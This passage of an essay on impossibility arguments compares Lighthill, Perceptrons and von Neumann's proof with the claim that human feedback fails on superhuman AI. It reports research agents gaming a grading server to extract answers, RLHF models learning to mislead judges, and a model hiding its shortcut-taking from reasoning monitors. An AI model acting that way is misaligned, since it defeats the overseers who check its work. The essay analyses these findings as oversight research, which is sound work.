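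Lighthill and McCarthy met in June 1973 at the Royal Institution in London, in a debate for BBC television. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) lists Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory as the other speakers. The BBC's programme listing, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, took its title from Lighthill's thesis. In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to call chess the fruit fly of AI, and to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants and why anyone should call the field a failure after only 25 years. In a letter to the producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair but regretted the loss of Lighthill's remark that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out. The programme kept McCarthy's dig at the remark, but McCarthy thought the remark itself would have helped viewers judge how seriously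 to take Lighthill's pessimism about AI.

### British AI until 1982

The introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the council itself. According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research soon dried up. By 1979, Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff (Williams 2024).

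Some of this had causes other than Lighthill's report. Gregory had left Edinburgh in 1970, and those who stayed quarrelled so badly over administrative work and access to computers that the university considered splitting the department before the report came out. In 1974 the university gave Michie a separate unit. The next large British AI effort began with a review meeting in September 1982 on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which became part of the government's Alvey Programme for computing research. That November Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". In a 1986 interview, which Agar cites, he said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

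### The report's claims against later history

Lighthill had a good case in 1986. The commercial successes of the time were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to one narrow field, such as choosing the parts for a computer order. He had said this kind of program would work, and their other name, "knowledge-based systems", also fits his account.

Lighthill's claim about the combinatorial explosion is still true. No computer has searched chess to the end, and strong programs still depend on deciding which moves to ignore. McCarthy lost his bet in 1978, when the Scottish international master David Levy beat the best chess program in a match. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also fits Lighthill's account. It examined about 200 million positions per second on chips designed for chess, and engineers working with grandmasters developed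 its scoring formula.

The report's most important forecast was that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Lighthill gave this as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the work, and he refused to speculate beyond that century. The forecast was correct, and it contradicted scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

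He did worse on particular applications. He said handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. He called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", but in 1997 people could buy software that took dictation at normal speed. Both successes relied on learning from examples, and both came within the 25 years he was trying to foresee. His doubts about machine translation held up longer. Starting in 1977, a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, but translations of unrestricted text stayed poor for decades.

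The report was most clearly wrong in arguing that programs can succeed only if people put in detailed knowledge of each subject. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with just the rules of chess and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. The combinatorial explosion remained, but AlphaZero had learned which moves were worth examining. Language models have gone further, since they learn about thousands of subjects from text without anyone writing rules for each one. Although people wrote that text, Lighthill was talking about the knowledge programmers must build into a program for each problem, and they no longer have to do that.

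His forecast that AI would split up also came true for a while. Research on vision, speech, language and robots drifted into separate fields until general learning methods reunited them. That reunion counts against his verdict on B, because B's goal was a general-purpose program, but it counts less against his view of where progress would come from. David Rumelhart, who helped make backpropagation work, was a psychologist building models of the mind, which Lighthill would have put in C. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, came from a Google team working on translation, which belongs in A.

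## How can a limited result be told apart from a sweeping conclusion?

Minsky and Papert overreached in one passage about networks they had not analysed, and Lighthill overreached when he claimed that people must supply a program's knowledge of each subject. A careful reader could have found both weak points at the time by checking whether the evidence supported each claim. Six questions help readers check any argument that an approach cannot work in the same way.

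1. What exactly did anyone prove, if anything? A proof needs definitions, so a claim about "general intelligence" or "real understanding" has no proof behind it until someone defines those words.
2. Which class of systems does the result cover? The answer should include every condition, such as limits on size, time or information.
3. Does it concern the worst case or the typical case, and exact or approximate success?
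4. Does the approach, as people practise it, belong to that class? Theorists often study a simplified system because it is the only kind they can analyse.
5. What is the nearest extension that escapes the result, and what evidence do the critics have against it?
6. What observation would show that the conclusion is wrong?

The difference between exact and approximate success can be large, and it is easy to overlook. The parity theorem implies that a perceptron with 400 points, at most 40 of them feeding each detector, must get some pictures wrong. But if coin tosses decide which points are on, the number of active points will be between 180 and 220 about 96% of the time. If detectors of the same size share a weight, as in the parity proof, the machine's total is a polynomial in that number, of degree up to 40. Such a polynomial can cross zero 40 times, which is enough to get all 41 numbers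 from 180 to 220 right. So a perceptron that can't get every picture right could still get about 96% or more of random pictures right.

Nobody could build it, because it would have more than $10^{55}$ detectors. But that objection is about the resources required, and it has to be argued separately. Minsky and Papert did discuss resources, and believed their examples of absurdly large weights were "typical rather than exceptional". They also allowed that simple tasks might stay practical if people accept a good deal of imprecision.

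### The two historical cases

In *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), the survey at the centre of the published report, Lighthill advised readers torn between his view and the optimists' to look at chess programs as a test case.

| Question | *Perceptrons* | Lighthill |
|---|---|---|
| What did they prove? | Parity and connectedness need detectors that grow with the picture | Nothing beyond the arithmetic of $n^r$ |
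| Which class? | One trained unit on fixed detectors of limited width | No defined class; the evidence comes from projects tried by 1972 |
| Worst or typical case, exact or approximate? | Exact success on every picture | The count of paths is a worst case; the disappointments concern typical performance |
| Does the approach belong to the class? | Machines like the Mark 1 did; the many-layered networks that researchers wanted did not | Theorem provers that searched blindly fit the argument; programs that learn what to search do not |
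| Nearest escape, and the evidence against it? | Networks whose hidden layers learn; an "intuitive judgement" | Programs that learn their own knowledge; poor early results |
| What would refute it? | An efficient way to train hidden layers | A general learning system before 2001, or strong chess without human knowledge of the game |

*Perceptrons* has strong core results, but its extension of them to slightly different networks is weak. The book's introduction lists several kinds of perceptron, including the "Gamba perceptron", a two-layer network in which each detector is itself a small perceptron that may receive the whole picture. The parity network of 1986 had this form, apart from its smoother units, so Minsky and Papert had themselves defined the nearest kind of network that escaped the limits they proved.

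Besides theorems, Minsky and Papert also relied on experimental results, the kind of evidence Lighthill used. The introduction to *Perceptrons* says that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with results that were "generally disappointing". The machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks became harder, and making them bigger seldom helped much.

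Lighthill's argument has no formal core, so it is only as strong as the evidence of past failures he collected, which included little about machine learning. He judged that a machine could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and he reported that people did not consider learning programs applicable to chess "at present". Yet Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already improved by adjusting its own weights, and even Minsky and Papert, who were not enthusiasts, cited it as a case where simple learning was practical. Samuel's program did not refute Lighthill, because people had chosen the features it weighed, but it was a reason to be less sure of his conclusion.

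### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

*Perceptrons* makes clear which machines its theorems cover. In other cases, a theorem is correct but depends mostly on an assumption that looks too harmless to question. The best-known example comes from physics.

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the odds of each possible measurement result. Hidden variables would be extra facts about a particle that settle the result in advance. The odds would then reflect ignorance of those facts, as they do when physicists describe a gas without following every molecule. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that hidden variables cannot underlie quantum mechanics as it stands.

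Write $\langle A\rangle$ for the average result when physicists measure a quantity $A$ on many particles that they prepared in the same way. Von Neumann assumed that

$$\langle A+B\rangle = \langle A\rangle + \langle B\rangle$$

for any two quantities, even if nobody can measure both at once. Every state in quantum mechanics obeys this rule. But he also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix everything. In such a state, every measurement of $A$ gives the same result, so the average is that result, and the results themselves have to add up.

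They can't, as the physicist John Bell showed with a short calculation in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (Bell, 1982). Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, which we can call +1 and −1. Let $A$ be the spin along one axis, $B$ the spin along a second axis at right angles to it, and $D$ the spin along the diagonal between them. In quantum mechanics $D = (A+B)/\sqrt{2}$. If individual results obeyed this equation, $D$ would have to be

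$$\frac{\pm 1 \pm 1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which is either 0 or about ±1.41, and never the +1 or −1 that experimenters find. Anyone who accepts the assumption must therefore give up hidden variables.

The German philosopher Grete Hermann objected to the assumption in 1935, writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" (translated in Mermin and Schack, 2018, *Homer nodded*). She argued that although the averages add up for all the particles in a given quantum state, we cannot infer that they also add up for a subset picked out by some new feature, and that anyone who assumes no such feature exists is already assuming what von Neumann set out to prove. Few people noticed her objection, and Bell made it again independently in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell, 1966). He noted that an experimenter measures the diagonal spin by turning the magnet to a third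 position, not by combining two earlier readings, so there is no reason to expect the three results to fit together.

Bell also built a small model with a hidden variable that gives the right predictions for a single spin. In it, each particle whose spin along the diagonal is certain to be +1 has a hidden number, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. If the number is above about −0.354, a measurement of either $A$ or $B$ gives +1, and otherwise it gives −1. The number is high enough about 85% of the time, so the average of $A$ is about 0.85 − 0.15, or roughly 0.71, and so is the average of $B$. These are the quantum averages, and they add up correctly, since $(0.71+0.71)/\sqrt{2}$ is about 1. The individual results never add up correctly, because the same formula gives 1.41 or −1.41 for them, while the measured spin along the diagonal is always 1.

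David Bohm had published a much fuller counterexample in 1952, a theory in which every particle has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. Its statistical predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics for particles moving much slower than light. Bell had read in a book by Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, that von Neumann had settled the question. He later wrote that he "saw the impossible done" in Bohm's papers.

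Von Neumann's theorem covers only those hidden-variable theories in which individual results add up even for quantities that nobody can measure together. A hidden-variable theory doesn't need that property, but a physicist in 1940 might have thought the theorem covered all such theories. The assumption looks silly only in hindsight, according to *Loophole-free Bell inequality violations cannot disprove local realism* (2024). To find out what a theorem covers, a reader has to list its assumptions and check whether the approach in question must satisfy each one.

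Some assumptions are unstated. Later theorists used work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason to argue against hidden variables while assuming additivity only for quantities that experimenters can measure together. Bell found that this version tacitly assumes that a measurement's result does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. In 1982 he advised testing general reasoning against simple models. A model with one spin was enough to expose von Neumann's assumption.

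### Did von Neumann himself overreach?

Some philosophers of physics think that Hermann and Bell misread von Neumann. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that the addition rule defines the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it cannot be false. On this reading, von Neumann proved only that the properties particles have in a hidden-variable theory cannot be the quantities that quantum mechanics describes. Bohm's theory is consistent with that result. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a box is at rest until someone measures its momentum, and the measurement sets it moving.

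Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, adds that von Neumann called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. But in the same passage, von Neumann wrote that there was for the moment "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about causality in nature. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, blame part of the confusion on the English edition, which translates the German *prüfen* ("examine") as "prove", though they admit that Hermann probably read the German.

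Mermin and Schack reply to Bub and Dieks that von Neumann had already defined the sum in another assumption, by adding the mathematical objects that represent the two quantities. The rule about averages is then a further claim, which can be false. This seems right, since Bell's model uses that definition of the sum and still gives a definite result for every measurement. Both sides accept that the theorem is valid and that theories like Bohm's escape it, but they disagree about whether von Neumann saw this.

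Finding the decisive assumption does not always settle an argument. Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) compares von Neumann's proof with the usual reading of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov accepts the theorem but argues that it concerns one particular formula, which is stronger than consistency in its original sense. He gives a method, verifiable in ordinary arithmetic, for proving that any given derivation does not end in a contradiction. A sceptic can answer that this gives a separate proof for each derivation, and that we must already trust the system's proofs to conclude that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Listing assumptions cannot settle this dispute because it is about which statement should be called "consistency".

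### True extrapolations and strong informal arguments

An argument can do badly on all six questions and still have a true conclusion. Lighthill's forecast about general learning systems in the twentieth century was correct, although he had no theorem to support it. Minsky and Papert guessed wrong about layered networks, even though their book was full of theorems. Papert mentions critics of the Wright brothers who complained that a short hop on a beach did not prove that useful air transport was feasible. They were right that it wasn't proof, but the people who extrapolated from the hop correctly predicted that useful air transport was possible.

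A theorem about a simple system can also be fair evidence about a more complicated one. Papert thought that, given the results on perceptrons, people who built larger networks should show that they had escaped the same problems before making confident claims. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the key step in the proof also applies to the larger networks. The parity proof relies on each detector seeing only part of the picture, so it gives no reason to doubt what a network can compute when its hidden units receive the whole picture.

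Papert had a stronger argument about the effort of learning. Exclusive-or combines two tasks, outputting yes for one-zero and outputting yes for zero-one, and each is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, the added difficulty of combining tasks can be arbitrarily large. He saw the 1986 network's slow learning as a mild case of the same difficulty.

Informal arguments also vary a lot in strength. A record of failure counts for more if able people had good reasons to succeed and tried many different methods. Lighthill noted that computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess because a spectacular win over a strong player would help them sell machines, so a lack of interest couldn't explain the weak play of 1972. But all the programs he discussed relied on human knowledge to judge positions, so their results didn't show what a program could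 learn for itself.

The failure of one impossibility argument does not discredit the others in its field. In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can depend instantly on what someone does to another far away. Bell wondered whether every theory with hidden variables must have this feature, and in 1964 he proved that any that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics must. At the end of his 1982 article, Bell suggests that impossibility proofs prove "lack of imagination", but he exempts the proofs about distant influences, which include his own.

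## Must human feedback fail once models outgrow their judges?

The claim that human feedback will stop working on AI systems smarter than the people who give it rests on an intuitive argument rather than a theorem. The argument is that feedback training rewards the answers people judge to be good, so if people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, training will reward the wrong things.

The argument needs three premises: people cannot reliably judge work beyond their own ability, a model that learns from a judge's verdicts inherits the judge's errors, and no possible aid would let the judge evaluate such work reliably. If any of these is false, human feedback might still work.

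OpenAI asserted only the first premise when it wrote in 2023 that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". It bet against the other two by planning to give judges AI assistance and to study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to that statement, later made a broader claim about human supervision. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that feedback training relies on people being able to understand and supervise what AI systems do, which "fundamentally won't scale to superhuman systems". He compared future supervisors to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates", but he thought a very concerted effort might change the outcome.

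### Checking is often easier than doing

OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization*, from later in 2023, gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code, which even experts would find very hard to understand. It is a good example, but people can often check work that they could not have done. For instance, nobody knows a practical way to recover two secret 300-digit primes from their product on an ordinary computer. But if an AI system named the primes, a laptop could multiply them and confirm the answer almost instantly.

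Developers already rely on automatic checks for some tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run generated code against tests, so nobody has to inspect each response. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many steps have no such check, so developers fall back on reward models and AI judges, whose scores are only a proxy for what people want.

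Judges who can't solve a problem may still know something useful about it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease but can say it isn't a heart condition. Suppose every question has four possible answers, each from a different specialty. For each question, the researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, the model passes as long as it didn't choose the answer from that field.

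A model that gives the right answer always passes. A model that gives a wrong one passes two times out of three, because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong options. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $q$ is the share of questions it passes, then

$$q = A + \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 3q - 2$$

A model that passes 90% of the time is therefore right about 70% of the time. The researchers can work this out even though none of the specialists could have answered the questions alone. But when accuracy is around 70%, they need almost four times as many questions to measure it as precisely as they would with an answer key.

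The method requires a list of options that includes the right one, and a reliable expert for each. Nobody has such a list for a program of a million lines. So people without help will probably struggle to judge open-ended work beyond their ability, but this is not a general law about weaker judges.

### A student can be better than its teacher

To find out whether a model inherits its judge's errors, researchers need a judge who is weaker than the model, and they need the correct answers so that they can count the errors. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the place of the human judge. It labels a set of examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers test the stronger model against the correct answers. They usually report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

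$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score of student taught by weak model} - \text{score of weak model}}{\text{score of student taught with correct answers} - \text{score of weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the student gets 80% right after learning from correct answers. If the student gets 75% right after learning from the weak model, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 would mean the student did no better than the weak model.

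A student can do better than the only source of its labels if the errors in those labels don't follow a pattern that the student can learn. Suppose a teacher labels yes-or-no questions, is right 70% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random. For any question, the label the teacher is most likely to give is still the correct one, so a student that learns to predict the most likely label will always be right. Now suppose a different teacher always prefers the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is better 70% of the time. A student that learns this habit perfectly will be right only 70% of the time.

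A strong model may already represent the difference between good and bad answers. If so, the labels only need to indicate which distinction the teacher means.

In OpenAI's first experiments, GPT-4 learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and came close to GPT-3.5's level on a range of language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model has to do. The researchers also warned that a small model may be a poor stand-in for a person, because future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

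### Two researchers and nine agents

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to have many copies of it work on the problem. Jan Leike, who co-wrote that plan, later moved to Anthropic, where he and others tried a small version of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to raise the PGR when a student learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

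Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to begin. They shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Both models they trained were small, with about 4 billion parameters in the student and half a billion in the teacher.

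One of their methods, which scored 0.93, shows how a student can filter out its teacher's mistakes. Whether answer A is better than answer B shouldn't depend on which comes first, so the method searches the strong student's internal activity, without using labels, for a signal that reverses when the answers swap places. In training, it gives more weight to examples where this signal agrees with the teacher and very little to the rest. It then adjusts the student further so that its judgments become confident and stay the same in both orders.

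For small models on this task, the experiment refutes the claim that a student must inherit its teacher's errors. It is much weaker evidence about supervising a superhuman system, because the agents relied on correct answers to find their training methods. The students were supposed to learn only from weak labels, but the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that used the correct answers to calculate a PGR. People who supervise a system on work they can't judge don't have correct answers to check it against.

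The agents also cheated. An agent could find the correct answer to a question by changing only its prediction for that question and checking whether the score rose. In a coding task, agents ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

Anthropic disqualified the results and tried two of the honest methods on tasks the agents had not used in their search. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

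The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls this a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method apparently was not tested at that scale. They suspect the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, because they asked it to pick A or B without letting it reason first. They may be right, but until someone repeats the trial with a better signal, there is no evidence that the gains carry over to production models.

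### Ten failures that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents a more practical job. For each of ten alignment failures, the agents had to invent a training method that improved a small model's scores on several safety tests without making it less capable. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

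The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the smallest gain on giving in to users and the largest on exploiting flaws in a stated goal. They also helped on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents because, unlike the researchers, they could revise their methods after seeing the results.

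One part of the study comes close to the situation that worries OpenAI, in which a weaker supervisor has to align a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was helping to align, scoring 156 against 158 on the capability index the researchers used.

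Chen and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that are hard to supervise, which are the tasks the supervision argument is about. They say they did this for safety, because flawed human judgment on such tasks could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. In their study, they use a benchmark to judge whether a fix works. Their results show that weaker systems can do a good deal of alignment work when somebody has already found a way to measure success, but they say this may not carry over to harder research.

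### Errors that training rewards

Random mistakes by human judges tend to cancel out, but judges also make mistakes that a model can provoke, for example by sounding confident or by writing code that is hard to read. Training for approval rewards these behaviours when they win approval, so the model can learn to routinely exploit a weakness that judges show only occasionally.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues had participants judge models' answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages, with three to ten minutes for each answer. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programming problems.

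This is the best evidence for the pessimists because it shows the whole mechanism in one experiment. But people could have judged these tasks correctly with enough time. The failure can therefore happen long before models are superhuman, and ordinary remedies, such as more time for the judges or better tests of the code, may help.

A training run at Google had a similar effect by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut openly (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took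 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google gives it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is therefore evidence against one way of applying feedback, which developers can avoid. It also shows how badly a supervisor can be misled, since anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

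Models don't always inherit their judges' errors, since students sometimes outperform weak teachers. But they do seem to inherit errors that follow a pattern and earn reward, and these matter most if a system becomes much better at persuasion than its judges are at resisting it.

### A trillion steps in forty rounds

Even if people can't judge a superhuman system's work on their own, they might be able to with help from another AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made the best-known proposal of this kind in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

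Suppose that two systems have run the same calculation of a trillion steps and report different results. A person who checked one step per second would need more than 31,000 years to go through it. Instead, the judge asks one debater for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the other debater accepts that state, their disagreement must have arisen in the second half. If the other debater rejects it, the disagreement arose in the first half. Half of the steps drop out either way, and the judge repeats the question for the half that remains. After $k$ rounds, the number of disputed steps is

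$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^k}$$

Since $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion, about 40 rounds reduce the dispute to a single step, such as the addition of two numbers. The judge checks that step and learns who was wrong.

Irving and colleagues also proved a more general result about a judge who can do only a modest amount of calculation. Such a judge can confirm any claim that has a short proof with the help of one adviser, even one who may be lying. If two opposed debaters both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question that a computer with a modest amount of memory could answer, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe this second class of questions is far larger than the first. It includes who wins from a given position in many kinds of board game.

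This result is limited in scope, like the theorems in *Perceptrons*, but it favours the optimists. The judge in the proof is vastly weaker than the debaters and still reaches the right verdict, which rules out any argument that judges must fail simply because a system is far more capable than they are. Such proofs are unusual in the field. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) points out that existing methods typically offer experimental evidence but no formal guarantee.

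### A flaw that nobody can find

Halving works because the honest debater has run the whole calculation and knows the correct state at every point. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano argued that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught this way by building a long argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong.

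For example, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by an odd prime $N$ always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The same test works quickly on most 600-digit numbers that aren't prime, even if nobody can find their factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater says such a number is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The debater splits this range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which and has to guess. The range contains about $10^{300}$ candidates, so narrowing it to a single number takes about a thousand guesses. After one wrong guess, the debate may continue in a range that contains no factor, where everything the dishonest debater says is true. At the end the judge tests one number, finds that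 it doesn't divide $N$, and picks the wrong winner.

Here the honest debater could fix this by taking the judge through the remainder calculation. But a model may have learned what it knows from millions of training examples and be unable to lay it out step by step. It could still tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepts this reply will therefore also reject long arguments that are correct.

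Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it can succeed without finding the flaw. In the example, it could give each half of the range an even chance of containing the factor, and a prover that can't locate the factor either couldn't improve on that estimate.

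The guarantee holds only if the argument has what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about factors is not stable. If each of the $10^{300}$ candidates has one chance in $10^{300}$ of being a factor, then on average there is one factor, but if each has no chance, the number is prime. Nobody could show a judge the difference between those two probabilities for a single candidate. So even an honest prover would need a different, stable argument to establish that a number is prime.

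No one knows whether the important questions about AI systems have sturdy arguments. People may well be able to support "this program contains no backdoor" with several independent kinds of evidence, or the claim may depend on the absence of one bad line among millions, which looks a lot like the search for a factor. Obfuscated arguments defeat the simplest form of debate, but the reply shows that they don't defeat every form. Neither result establishes how often real questions have sturdy arguments.

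### Judges in experiments

The proofs assume that a judge gets the last, simple step right and that the debaters play well. Experiments with real judges have given mixed results.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue over questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The researchers also tested a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. In that test, stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. This suggests that debate works because each debater has an opponent. But the debaters' advantage was access to the story, and the judges might have done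 worse with debaters who could also reason better than they could.

Simpler aids have done poorly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and had them judge its answers to difficult questions. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second experiment, participants searched online for evidence and became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

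Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 study in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the assistant longer were less likely to be right. The original gains may have come largely from people answering on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the assistant. That strategy helps less and less as models come to know everything their judges know. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments that fits this explanation. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were the stronger partner, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

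Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players on the scale that chess players use, called Elo. If the overseer's rating at the game is $g$ points lower, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{g/400}}$$

which is 50% for equal players and about 9% for a gap of 400 points. A gap in general ability doesn't turn into the same gap in every game, so the researchers estimated the relation separately for four of them. They also allowed the overseer to work through a chain of models, each of which supervises one slightly stronger than itself.

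When a model was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding the liar in a group), 10% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Larger gaps lowered all four rates.

A safeguard that fails half the time is too unreliable to depend on. Still, these figures come from a model fitted to the AI systems and rules of 2025, and they differ widely between games. Debate did about five times as well as the search for backdoors at the same gap in ability. This suggests that the gap isn't the only thing that affects the outcome, and that better methods may be possible.

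### Current techniques and all possible techniques

The supervision argument has little support from proofs. Some theorems cover parts of learning from feedback, such as preferences, sampling and proxy rewards. But the theorems that deal directly with a weak judge and a much stronger system are about debate, and they mostly favour the judge.

OpenAI's version of the argument covers techniques that rely on people to evaluate a model's answers, as developers used them in 2023. Aschenbrenner's version covers any method that depends on people understanding what an AI system does, and nobody has defined that class precisely enough to prove anything about it. Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model gives feedback according to written principles, which Overman and Bayati describe as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. An argument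 about unaided human raters therefore applies to only part of what developers do today.

Typical and worst cases are hard to separate here because training changes which cases are typical. Even if judges are right about nearly all of a model's answers at first, the few that fool them will become common if training rewards them, as happened in the 2024 experiment on misleading answers.

The most immediate ways to avoid this failure are to help the judge and to train student models that outperform their teachers. The evidence against these approaches is disappointing experiments with simple aids, falling success rates in games, and a production trial that showed no clear gain. This evidence is respectable, and better than the "intuitive judgement" that Minsky and Papert offered against layered networks. But it comes from only a few years of attempts, mostly with small models or inexpert judges,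 and there have also been some real successes.

The premise that people without help can't reliably judge open-ended work beyond their ability is largely true. The premise that models inherit their judges' errors is false as a general rule but probably true of errors that win reward. The premise that no aid can close the gap is an extrapolation, and the sweeping version of the argument depends on it. OpenAI's sentence is much easier to defend because it doesn't include that premise.

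An experiment could weaken either side's case. Researchers would train a production model on the verdicts of a much weaker judge, using any aids they liked, on questions whose answers only outside experts knew. They would have to choose their method without seeing those answers, and the experts would mark the results afterwards. If the model did nearly as well as one trained on the experts' own answers, on many kinds of task and with a wide gap between judge and model, the claim that no aid can work would be hard to maintain. If able teams kept failing, the pessimists would have a stronger case, though only about the methods those teams had tried.

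## What do the theorems about learning from feedback rule out?

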